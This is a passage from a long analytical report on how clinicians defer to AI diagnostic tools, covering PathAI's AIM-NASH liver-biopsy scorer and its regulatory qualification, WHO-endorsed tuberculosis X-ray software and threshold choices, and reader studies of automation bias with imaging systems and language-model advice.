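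A pathologist who thinks a biopsy is stage 2 but signs it out as stage 3 is complying with the rule rather than deferring to the program. This distinction makes another of PathAI's results hard to interpret. On 79 slides that more than one pathologist read with AIM-NASH, every pair agreed perfectly about lobular inflammation. Without the program, the kappas for pairs of pathologists ranged from −0.05, slightly worse than chance, to 0.47. The program may have persuaded them all, but the rule could have produced much the same agreement among pathologists who still privately differed by a point.

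EMA's opinion reports no test of over-reliance. PathAI did not plant wrong scores to see whether pathologists would catch them in any of the studies the opinion describes, although researchers have run such experiments with other medical images. EMA was concerned that a trial would mix machine scores for most slides with human scores for the rejected ones. It advised drug companies to check whether a drug's measured effect changes when they use the machine's scores for the rejected slides too.

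Pathologists may have rejected few scores because the machine is seldom wrong by two points, or because they did not look hard enough to notice when it was. PathAI's fibrosis figures don't show which explanation is right. After the pathologists' review, 32 of the 1,429 final stages (2.2%) still differed from the panel's by at least two. The pathologists may have missed errors in those cases, or they may have been right and the panel wrong.

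### Validation by the experts whom the program replaces

Nobody can say who was right about those biopsies because the panel's opinion is the only standard available. Companies wanted a machine because expert pathologists disagree, but PathAI trained AIM-NASH on expert pathologists' scores and tested it by its agreement with other expert pathologists. The EMA expects trials to use AIM-NASH and one pathologist instead of the panel, which was the standard used to validate AIM-NASH.

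PathAI was open about much of this. Its first set of answers to EMA, *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* (2023), said that the program's apparent tendency to score too high or too low probably depends on which experts sit on the panel. Two cautious pathologists may agree on low ballooning scores where two others would agree on higher ones. In its later answers, the company called the gold standard "imperfect" or "variable" and warned against reading agreement with it as true sensitivity or specificity. The abstract of the published study, *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool* (2024), is less careful. It describes assisted pathologists as better at "accurately assessing" inflammation and ballooning, although such claims are based on agreement with a panel.

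The agreement is still informative, because an individual pathologist's score mixes what most experts would say with her own habits and mistakes, and AIM-NASH removes some of these. On inflammation and ballooning, it predicted a panel's decision better than a typical expert did. The test cannot show whether experts as a group are roughly right about ballooning, but if they are, AIM-NASH is also better than a typical expert at measuring it.

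The choice of comparison also made the test easier to pass. PathAI compared its program mainly with single pathologists, although trials would use it in place of a panel. EMA noticed this and asked for more evidence, so PathAI built two panel scores for each case from the existing readings and compared the assisted pathologists with them. The assisted pathologists agreed with the reference panel a little less well than a second panel did, but the difference was within the margin of 0.1. EMA found this reassuring. FDA based its decision on the finding that assisted pathologists matched expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did.

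EMA also compared the results with earlier research, in which pathologists had reached kappas of 0.75 to 0.84 for fibrosis, well above AIM-NASH's 0.65. EMA's opinion states that the earlier researchers calculated kappa in the same way as PathAI. But PathAI had corrected this point in January 2024, a year before EMA adopted the opinion, explaining that the earlier researchers had used a different method, which tends to give higher values. AIM-NASH's shortfall is therefore probably smaller than EMA's comparison suggests.

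#### The value of consistency

PathAI's main reply to worries about accuracy is that a trial also needs scores that do not vary with the reader. This is a good argument, because random errors shrink the measured effect of a drug. Suppose fibrosis really improves in 40% of patients who take a drug and 20% of those who take a placebo. A reader who gets one answer in five wrong at random will report improvement in 44% of the first group and 32% of the second. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, and the company would need roughly three times as many patients to detect it. A reader who always scored one stage too high would do much less damage, because the error would affect both the first and last biopsies and mostly cancel out.

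AIM-NASH is more consistent than pathologists. When PathAI scanned the same slides on three different days, the program gave the same score 93% to 96% of the time, depending on the feature. When three sites scanned them, agreement fell to 85% to 91%. Pairs of pathologists gave the same score for 45% to 70% of slides. EMA expects more consistent scores to let companies get clearer evidence from smaller trials and bring effective treatments to patients sooner.

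However, consistent errors cancel out only if they are the same size at every stage, and AIM-NASH's are not. It moves some stage 1 biopsies up and others down. The EMA asked how this might affect trial results, and PathAI reanalysed paired biopsies from 353 patients in two trials. Both assisted and unaided pathologists tended to find more improvement than the panel had, though the assisted pathologists found slightly less than the unaided ones.

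PathAI also ran the program on several finished trials, this time with no pathologist checking it. In a trial of the drug pegbelfermin, AIM-NASH's readings showed a statistically significant benefit where the human readings had not. In a trial of semaglutide, they showed a clearer link between dose and response, but smaller effects at the lower doses. In a large trial of resmetirom, they confirmed the benefit that the pathologists had found. EMA was reassured that the changes went in both directions. That is some evidence against a bias in favour of drugs, but it doesn't establish that the pegbelfermin result was right. AIM-NASH could have produced that result by detecting a real effect that people missed or by being consistently wrong about some biopsies.

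Patients' later outcomes are better evidence, because survival does not depend on anyone's opinion of a slide. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* reports that the program's scores strongly predicted how long patients with stage 3 or stage 4 fibrosis lived without their disease progressing. This only partly removes the circularity. The scores that predicted survival were continuous and can register small differences, whereas trials use whole points and stages. The finding also does not establish whether the program predicts survival better than a panel would.

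### What EMA and FDA have approved

EMA adopted its opinion on AIM-NASH in February 2025, and FDA qualified it that December, the first time FDA had qualified an AI tool for drug development. Both decisions concern clinical trials. EMA's opinion allows companies to use AIM-NASH to choose patients and measure results, and the agency can accept the evidence as scientifically valid. Neither agency told hospital doctors to use it for diagnosis. Consistent readings also help a patient in an ordinary clinic less than they help a trial, because she needs her own stage to be right, and averaging over hundreds of patients won't correct an error in it.

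The European qualification covers only the current "locked" version, which does not learn from new slides. If PathAI makes major changes, it may have to apply again. EMA has no procedure for approving small updates, so a company that uses an updated version must document every change when it applies to sell its drug. EMA warns that even a locked program can perform worse as patients, scanners and laboratory procedures change, and it admits that nobody has yet found a satisfactory way to manage this. PathAI collected all its validation data in the United States, and very few of the biopsies came from patients with no fibrosis, so it plans to monitor the program's performance in new trials.

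### Tuberculosis X-rays with no human reader

For decades, health workers have used chest X-rays to look for tuberculosis, but many places have too few people trained to read them, and trained readers often disagree. In 2021 WHO recommended that CAD software may replace human readers of digital chest X-rays for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional, meaning WHO expects the right choice to depend on local circumstances, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence behind it as low.

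WHO recommends the software for screening and triage. Screening looks for tuberculosis in people who have not sought care, of whom fewer than 5% typically have it. Triage sorts people who come to a clinic with symptoms or risk factors, of whom 10% to 20% typically have it. In both cases, the software scores each X-ray, and people whose scores exceed a threshold go on to further tests.

The experts who advised WHO looked at three programs, CAD4TB, Lunit Insight CXR and qXR. They considered only independent evaluations that used X-rays the developers had never had access to, and they did not know which program had produced which results. For each program they used the threshold that detected 90% of pulmonary tuberculosis cases, and they compared its specificity with that of human readers. The evaluations used laboratory tests for the bacteria to establish who had the disease. This avoids the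 circularity of the liver biopsies, because a program that copied radiologists' mistakes would do badly when checked against laboratory tests.

The accuracy of the software and the human readers varied so much between places that the experts could not combine the studies into one estimate. The two ranges of accuracy overlapped substantially, and the experts concluded that software and people differed little. They added that the comparison might be unfair to the software, because in many clinics the person reading the X-ray has no radiology training and is less skilled than the readers in the studies.

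The endorsement has limits that a patient's result will not show. The experts had no data on whether the software could detect other lung diseases, and WHO lists this as a drawback of using it alone. Software designed to detect only tuberculosis may give a low score to an X-ray on which a radiologist might notice a tumour. The recommendation also may not apply to tuberculosis outside the lungs or to cases that laboratory tests do not confirm. It covers the three programs and any other brand that does at least as well in independent tests.

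For triage, WHO expects people with a low score to be investigated further for other diseases. People in a screening programme usually feel well, so those with a low score are likely to go home.

### Who chooses the threshold

WHO leaves each programme to choose its own threshold, which determines how many people with tuberculosis the programme misses and how many without the disease it calls back. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have tuberculosis, and is considering two thresholds. The lower one gives 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and the higher one gives 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity.

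| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People with tuberculosis whom the software flags | 90 | 80 |
| People with tuberculosis whom it misses | 10 | 20 |
| False alarms | 2,970 | 1,485 |
| People who need a further test | 3,060 | 1,565 |

The lower threshold finds ten more people with tuberculosis but requires 1,495 more tests. A programme with plenty of tests might well think this worthwhile, since an untreated patient may become very ill and infect others. But a programme with only 1,600 tests should choose the higher threshold, because the lower one would leave almost half of the flagged people untested. If the programme chose whom to test at random, it would find about 47 cases instead of 80.

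At a clinic where 15% of patients have tuberculosis, the lower threshold would find 150 more cases among 10,000 patients and cause 1,275 more false alarms, if each threshold kept the sensitivity and specificity it had in the screening programme. That is about 8.5 false alarms for each extra case, compared with almost 150 in the screening programme. However, WHO points out that screening tends to find earlier disease, which looks different on an X-ray, so a programme may need a different threshold to detect the same share of cases.

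A programme can work out its own threshold by X-raying a sample of local people, running the software on every image, and giving everyone a laboratory test whatever their score. It can then count the cases each threshold would have missed and the false alarms it would have caused. This is expensive because nearly all the tests come back negative. If 1% of people have tuberculosis, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten cases, so each case the software misses lowers the estimated sensitivity by about ten percentage points. To get 100 cases, the programme would have to test about 10,000 people.

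Testing only the people whom the software flags would save money, but the programme would find the software's false alarms and not the cases it misses. A threshold borrowed from the manufacturer or another country may be unreliable, given the variation that WHO found between places. Even a good local threshold may not last, because a new version of the software can give the same X-ray a different score and so change how many cases the programme misses at that threshold.

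The nurse who receives the result sees only whether a patient is above or below the threshold. If she has not been trained to read X-rays, she has no reading of her own to give up, so she isn't deferring as a radiologist would be. But she may have information the software lacks, such as that the patient has been coughing for a month and his brother has tuberculosis. If his score is just below a threshold that the programme raised because it was short of tests, she has good reason to send him for a test anyway. She can act on that reason only if she knows why the programme set the threshold where it did and is allowed to override the result.

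## Experiments with images: what readers do when the machine is wrong

PathAI's studies did not show how often pathologists would catch a wrong score from AIM-NASH. Other researchers have tested how clinicians handle a machine's mistakes on mammograms, brain scans, X-rays and tissue slides. The clinicians often gave the machine's wrong answer, but the rate depended on who was reading and how the researchers counted.

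### How a reader study isolates deference

In a reader study, researchers know the correct diagnosis for each image, for example from a biopsy or years of follow-up. They may invent the machine's errors or choose cases that a real system got wrong, and they don't tell the clinicians which outputs are incorrect.

Researchers need to know how clinicians read the same scans without the machine, so that they can count the correct answers the clinicians abandoned for the machine's wrong ones. Suppose the machine is wrong about 100 scans, and a radiologist gives its wrong answer for 70 of them. If she would have made the same 70 mistakes alone, the machine did no harm. If she would have made only 30 mistakes alone, it misled her at least 40 times.

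Some researchers have the radiologist commit to an answer, then show her the machine's output and let her revise, as Rosbach and colleagues did with tumour cells. Any revision is then almost certainly due to the machine's output, but committing first may make her less willing to change her answer than she would be in a clinic where the machine's answer appears first. Other researchers have her read the same images twice, some weeks apart, once with the machine and once without. This avoids the effect of committing first, but readers often disagree with their own earlier readings, so some answers would have changed even without the machine.

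### Twelve wrong suggestions in forty mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with the help of a simulated system that the radiologists believed was a new AI. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category from the standard BI-RADS scale, on which 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 indicate suspected cancer. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

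| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A radiologist who followed the system 80% of the time, whether it was right or wrong, would score 80% on its correct suggestions and at most 20% on its wrong ones. The inexperienced radiologists' results look much like that. The very experienced radiologists accepted correct suggestions about as often but resisted more of the wrong ones, so they could recognize some of the errors. They also showed less bias when the system suggested too high a category, averaging 1.2 on the study's measure, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 4.0 for the inexperienced.

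The radiologists had a suggestion in front of them every time, so the 60-point gap in the table, between 79.7% and 19.8% accuracy, combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Sánchez describes the gap as a fall in accuracy, but according to Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with reading without AI. If the inexperienced radiologists would have graded 55% of the mammograms correctly alone (an invented figure), right suggestions added about 25 points and wrong ones took away about 35. If the 12 mammograms were also harder than the others, the wrong suggestions did even less harm.

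Other features of the design probably exaggerate the effect too. The radiologists had no real patients to worry about, and they had to choose the exact category, even though confusing a 4 with a 5 matters less to a patient than confusing a 2 with a 5.

The effect of the high error rate is harder to judge. Radiologists in a clinic would receive fewer wrong suggestions, but they might accept a larger share of them than the radiologists in this experiment did. Frequent errors give readers more chances to become suspicious, whereas software that has been right for months can make them complacent.

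### Experiments with an unaided comparison

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries, on 20 brain scans, reading each scan both with and without AI. Where the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The numbers are small, but the inexperienced readers clearly changed their answers, and the experiment includes the comparison with unaided reading that the mammography experiment lacked.

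Experience protected readers less when the machine missed something. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the UK's National Health Service interpreted 60 mammograms alone, and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. Half of the readers had at least 14 years' experience. For the 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI.

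Eye tracking showed that, on the missed cancers, readers' eyes settled on fewer points per second with the AI (0.44) than without it (0.47). This may be part of the explanation, but the change is too small to account for such a large drop in sensitivity by itself. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers took a median of 25 seconds over mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds over those with four or more.

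Another 14 mammograms came from women without cancer in whom the AI had marked something. Specificity on these rose from 21% to 39% when readers used the AI, even though its marks were false alarms. A likely reason is that the system displayed any area that scored at least 10 out of 100, and readers may have taken a low score as reassurance. AuntMinnie describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when they read without the AI. Only two did with the AI, which gave its marks scores of 10 and 35. If this explanation is right, readers were following the AI both when it was wrong about cancers and when its low scores reassured them about healthy women. However, everyone read without the AI first, and both changes would also have occurred if readers had become less willing to recall women in the second round.

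Filippo Pesapane and colleagues tested whether it helps radiologists to form an opinion before seeing an AI's, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. They shifted 30% of an AI system's grades by one category, making them wrong but plausible, and tested six breast radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's grade first, they followed the wrong grade in 65 of 180 readings (36%). When they graded first and then saw the AI's grade, they abandoned a correct grade for a wrong one in 61 of 180 (34%). Forming an opinion first therefore seems to have protected them very little. The protection may have been even smaller than these figures suggest, because the 65 may include mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway, whereas they had first graded all 61 of the others correctly.

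The two most experienced of the six readers followed wrong advice 30.0% of the time when it came first, compared with 41.7% for the two least experienced. With groups this small, the difference is weak evidence about experience in general.

### The same advice from a machine or a human

A reader might follow wrong advice because she respects AI, or because any confident answer is hard to disregard. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, separated these possibilities by changing only the stated source of the advice. They sent eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, each with a short description of the patient and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers attributed it to an AI system in half of the design and to an experienced radiologist in the other half. For each doctor, they randomly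 chose two of the eight X-rays to come with wrong advice.

Because of this random choice, every X-ray came with right advice for some doctors and wrong advice for others, so the wrong advice did not fall mainly on hard cases, as it may have in the first mammography experiment. But like Dratsch and colleagues, the researchers had no group without advice, so they could not tell how much the right advice helped and how much the wrong advice hurt.

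Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague, while the other doctors showed no significant difference. The label had no significant effect on either group's diagnoses, but the quality of the advice had a large effect. Radiologists did about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors about 38% better. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, found a similar gap between trust and behaviour with written cases. Participants trusted wrong advice less than right advice but still accepted half of the wrong advice.

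The result counts against the idea that doctors defer because a machine has special prestige. It is weaker evidence against prestige in general, since the human source was an experienced radiologist, whose opinion these doctors had good reason to respect. They might have ignored the same advice from a medical student. The study may also have been too small to detect a modest effect of the label.

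Gaube and colleagues also conclude that doctors vary widely in how easily wrong advice misleads them, but their results provide hardly any evidence of lasting differences between individuals. Of the radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, and another 28% were right both times. Chance alone would produce nearly the same split, because if every radiologist had a 50% chance of being misled each time, 25% would be wrong twice and 25% right twice. Among the other doctors, 42% were wrong both times and 17% were right both times, which is also close to what chance would produce if each doctor had about a 62% chance of being wrong each time.

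#### Official endorsement

None of these experiments compared two identical systems, one recommended by a medical body and the other not. The closest is *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, in which some participants watched videos before reading 15 mammograms. In the videos, authorities in medical AI and imaging informatics presented the strengths of medical AI, its pitfalls, or both. The experiment therefore varied what experts said about AI in general, not whether a guideline recommended a particular score.

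An experiment could test the effect of official endorsement by copying the method of Gaube and colleagues. Every doctor would get the same wrong eGFR or biopsy score, and half of them would read that a national guideline recommends the method behind it. Without such an experiment, one can only guess how much more doctors defer to a reference because it is official. The effect may be small, since labeling advice as coming from "AI" or an "experienced radiologist" made little difference to doctors' answers in their study. But a guideline could have a larger effect than those labels, because a doctor might have to justify departing from it.

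### Ninety-three matches with a wrong prediction

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists each read 658 cases twice, once with the help of an AI system called PulmoFoundation and once without it. The two readings took place four weeks apart in random order, giving 5,264 pairs of readings. The pathologists had to decide, for example, whether a tumour had started in the lung or spread there, or whether tissue removed during an operation was cancerous.

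With the system, their accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%. The system displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and in 93 of these (77.5%) the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it. Guo and colleagues describe this as pathologists adopting the wrong label. Their own comparison with the unaided readings suggests that adoption is too strong a word for most of the 93:

| Final diagnosis when the system was wrong | Readings |
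|---|---|
| Matched the system; pathologist had been right unaided | 12 |
| Matched the system; pathologist had already been wrong unaided | 81 |
| Correct | 26 |
| Neither correct nor a match | 1 |
| Total | 120 |

Hard slides explain the large middle group. Across the whole trial, pathologists working alone were wrong about 17% of the time. On the slides the system got wrong, they were wrong at least 68% of the time (81 of 120) when working alone. The same slides were evidently hard for both. Two of the four tasks had only two possible answers, so a pathologist who misread one of these slides alone had given the system's answer before seeing it.

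It is risky to count every match with a wrong AI suggestion as automation bias. The breast imaging experiment in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* scores any such match as biased, even if the trainee would have chosen the same wrong answer alone.

When the system was wrong, the pathologists gave up at least 31% of the correct answers they had reached alone. They had been right alone in at most 39 of the 120 readings with a wrong prediction, and they abandoned the correct answer in 12. Pesapane's radiologists, counted the same way, gave up at least 34%. Dividing the 12 by all 120 readings gives only 10%, which understates how often the system misled the pathologists because it includes readings in which they had no correct answer to abandon. Some of the 12 changes may have been ordinary inconsistency, since the pathologists also went from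 right to wrong in 20 other readings. But those 20 came from more than 4,000 readings in which they had been right alone, so inconsistency is unlikely to account for 12 in 39 unless it is far worse on hard slides.

The 120 readings also probably come from only 15 cases, each read by all eight pathologists, so a few different slides could have changed the 77.5% considerably.

The other 81 matches may not have been harmless either. A pathologist who is unsure of her diagnosis may ask a colleague or order another stain. If the machine's answer matches her mistake, she has less reason to do either. The pathologists' average confidence rose from 8.3 to 9.1 out of 10 when they had the system, but Guo and colleagues did not test what the pathologists would have done next with a real patient.

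Following the system was a good policy for the patients as a group. When pathologists had it, they corrected 477 of their own errors and changed a right answer to a wrong one in 32 readings. They would have done even better by deferring more, because the system was right in 97.7% of readings, six percentage points more often than the pathologists who used it. They must therefore have rejected its correct answer more than 300 times, while they matched its wrong answer 93 times.

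That calculation depends on how accurate the system is at the task. When Guo and colleagues tested it on consecutive patients at the same hospital, it wrongly predicted that cancer had spread to the lymph nodes in 95 of 300 patients whose nodes were clear. Pathologists in the trial did not use the system for that prediction. If they abandoned correct answers at the same rate on a task where the system errs this often, they would make far more mistakes because of it.

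### Why some readers resist

Other experimenters have found much less deference. Küper and colleagues studied 223 dermatologists in 2025 and found that they relied little on AI. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* concerns Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Examiners disregarded the AI's correct indications in nearly 16% of cases. Experts were more reluctant than non-experts to accept the AI's advice, and more likely to change to a wrong answer even when the AI was right.

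Experience also made a difference in the opposite situation. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers on X-rays of arms and hands. Participants gave their own answer, saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the algorithm, and then saw the algorithm's answer with its confidence as a percentage. The algorithm had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations, and it displayed 99.3% confidence in one of its wrong answers.

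When the algorithm was wrong, the students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4%, and the qualified radiographers' from 68.6% to 64.3%. When it was right, both groups improved by about the same amount, the students by 13.0 points and the qualified radiographers by 14.7. The difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance, since the final accuracy figures for wrong verdicts come from just 53 decisions by students and 39 by qualified radiographers. Many participants also viewed the X-rays on their phones. The participants' own reports are firmer evidence. Students said the verdict had changed their diagnosis 32.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for the qualified group, a statistically significant difference.

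Skill probably explains part of this variation. Students have little knowledge with which to question a confident AI diagnosis, while an experienced reader can inspect a marked artery and recognise a harmless anatomical variant. That ability helps only if the AI has marked something. When the AI did not mark a cancer, the experienced breast screeners in Taib's experiment would have had to search the whole image as carefully as if they were reading it alone.

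How much readers defer also depends on how reliable the machine seems during the experiment, which the experimenter can choose. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions in a row, whereas the algorithm shown to Rainey's participants was wrong almost half the time. After only three examinations each, their trust in it had fallen by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5.

Readers also resist the machine more easily when other people agree with them. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial of about 55,000 women in routine breast screening, an AI system acted as a third reader alongside two radiologists. DOTmed, a trade news site, reports that doctors recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI, compared with 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. When only the AI flagged a mammogram, both radiologists had read it and found nothing worth flagging. Recalling the woman would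 also have brought her more tests and worry. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had only their own opinion to weigh against the AI's output.

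## Experiments with written cases: language models and treatment advice

A CAD program marks a spot on a mammogram without giving a reason, whereas a language model writes out reasons for the diagnosis it suggests. Suppose a woman has chest pain and breathlessness two weeks after a long flight. The model might suggest a blood clot in the lung, citing the flight and the breathlessness, and recommend a scan. Her doctor can check this reasoning. If she also has a fever and a productive cough, which the model left out, the doctor has a specific reason to doubt the answer.

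The explanation can also persuade the doctor when it shouldn't. Unless she overlooked the flight and the breathlessness in the notes, a fluent paragraph that repeats them gives her no new evidence, though it may still feel like confirmation. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, Umerenkov and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained non-trivial errors. Sánchez thinks it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. Researchers could test it by giving two groups of doctors the same wrong explanation, worded confidently for one group and hesitantly for the other.

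Experience seems to help here, as it did with images. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which medical students deferred to wrong AI advice noticeably more than experienced doctors. Xu, one of the researchers, said that an expert can check an explanation against what she already knows, while a less experienced user may treat the explanation as part of the evidence. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, which used written breast-imaging cases, the odds of a biased answer were about 90% lower for the more advanced trainees. But the study had only 20 trainees, and the advanced ones would probably have made fewer mistakes even without advice.

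### Forty-four physicians trained in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) tested whether training protects doctors from automation bias. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly chose 22 physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The other 22 received unaltered recommendations.

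The main outcome was a score for diagnostic reasoning. According to *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's registration, physicians earned points for naming three plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported or opposed each one, for their top diagnosis and for sensible next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with partly flawed advice, and the gap after statistical adjustment was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

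The 14-point gap probably understates how badly the errors misled physicians. Both groups had sound advice on three of the cases and should have scored about equally on them, which would put the gap on the other three at around 28 points. Using ChatGPT was also voluntary, so the physicians who followed it were deferring to it rather than complying with a requirement. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted it. If the errors affected only those physicians, their scores on the flawed cases fell by roughly 40 points. These estimates assume that errors in some cases did not make physicians suspicious of sound advice in others.

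The trial had no group without AI advice, so KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), an announcement of a talk about this research, is mistaken in describing the 14 points as a drop "relative to unassisted physicians". As in the first mammography experiment, the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice, and estimates of that help differ widely. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored a median of 76% with a language model and 74% without one. If right advice adds only two points, nearly all of the gap in Qazi's trial is harm from wrong advice. But KAUST's announcement also reports that an AI literacy programme raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points in an earlier trial. If most of that gain came from using a model well, physicians with partly flawed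 advice may have done better overall than they would have alone.

The 2024 trial also shows physicians deferring too little. The language model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians working without it, so the physicians who had access to it must have disregarded a lot of sound advice.

### Wrong advice from any source

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that Qazi's trial doesn't isolate an effect specific to AI, because false information from any source would mislead a doctor. A textbook with the same errors might also have lowered the scores by 14 points.

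A control group that read the same flawed text but believed it came from a colleague or a textbook would settle the matter. If its scores fell just as far, Zwaan and her colleagues would be right, but if they fell less, doctors would be trusting the advice more because it came from a machine. Another group, given no advice at all, would separate the harm done by flawed advice from the loss of the help that correct advice provides.

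Their objection has some support from X-ray reading, where Gaube and colleagues found that relabelling the same advice as human or AI made no significant difference to diagnoses. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, made a similar comparison in primary care. They asked 372 Danish physicians to decide on written cases of possible urinary infection, before and after seeing a diagnostic signal. To isolate the effect of the source, they randomly presented the signal as either an AI prediction or an equally accurate result from a dipstick, the common urine test. To answer Zwaan, though, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with wrong advice written out at length, since neither a dipstick nor a bare prediction gives reasons.

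Whether doctors follow bad advice because it comes from AI matters for choosing a remedy. If the source is irrelevant, teaching doctors to be wary of AI will achieve less than teaching them to check any suggested diagnosis against the patient. Even then, language models would pose a problem that textbooks don't, because they can write a new error for each patient. An error in a textbook is the same for every reader, and someone eventually corrects it.

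### Citations that seemed to support a wrong answer

One common safeguard is to make the model cite sources so that doctors can check them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this in a study they registered in June 2026. Their system, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, passes the most relevant extracts to a language model, and displays the model's answer with the extracts it used. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer, rated whether each extract supported it, and could change their own answer.

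The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Six of those 23 changes can't have come from following CORA, because CORA was right in those cases.

Chanda and colleagues then looked at the decisions in which either the physician or CORA had started out right and the other wrong:

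| Physician's view of the extracts | CORA right, physician wrong | Physician switched to the right answer | CORA wrong, physician right | Physician abandoned the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 121 | 93 (77%) | 23 | 15 (65%) |
| None supports it | 50 | 17 (34%) | 25 | 2 (8%) |

Physicians who thought an extract supported a wrong answer gave up a correct one about two-thirds of the time, while those who saw no support for the wrong answer almost always kept their own. Chanda and colleagues suggest that an extract can be about the right disease or drug but lack the fact that would make the answer correct, and that the physicians did not reliably notice when that fact was missing.

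Relying on the extracts was nevertheless sensible. In the top row, CORA was right 121 times and wrong 23 times, so a physician who saw apparent support and switched had odds of about five to one of being right. Even in the bottom row, CORA was right twice as often as the physician. Overall, physicians rejected correct advice 61 times and abandoned a correct answer for wrong advice 17 times, so they lost more by trusting CORA too little than by trusting it too much. Had they always adopted CORA's answer, they would have been right in 87.5% of decisions instead of 82.6%. *AI Consilium* mentions a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians working with AI likewise did no better than the AI alone.

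The 65% comes from only 23 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also didn't control which extracts looked supportive, so they can't show that the extracts caused the physicians to switch. Physicians already convinced by CORA's answer may have read the extracts more generously. The study also had no group that saw the answer without citations, and some physicians may have corrected themselves simply because they had a second look.

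Chanda and colleagues also hid the name of the guideline or textbook behind each extract, because they wanted ratings of the text and not of its publisher. A doctor in a clinic would normally see that name. If a guideline's authority makes a supportive-looking extract more persuasive, physicians might abandon even more correct answers than they did in this study.

### Stated trust and accepted advice

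Surveys of how far hospital staff trust an AI system could be a poor guide to what staff do when its advice is wrong. Choudhury and colleagues gave each of 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short cases that included a diagnosis and recommendation attributed to AI. Ten recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one, rated it on a scale from 1 to 7, and then learned whether it had been correct. They gained ten points for a good decision and lost ten for a bad one.

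Participants' ratings combined trust, transparency and how likely they were to act on the advice. After adjustment, wrong recommendations scored 0.77 points lower than correct ones, so participants had some sense of which were worse. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748), along with about 84% of the correct ones. The first four recommendations were correct. When the first wrong one came, average trust in one of the two sets of cases fell from 5.4 to 3.6, but 16 of the 34 participants still accepted it.

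A nurse may reasonably give a recommendation a lower rating and still accept it because she has nothing better to offer, particularly as diagnosis isn't usually her job. Choudhury and colleagues did not ask participants for their own diagnosis, so nobody knows how many of the 374 acceptances replaced a correct opinion. The ratings are also averages, and many of the low ones may have come from participants who rejected the advice. The sample came from a paid online panel that did not verify professional licences.

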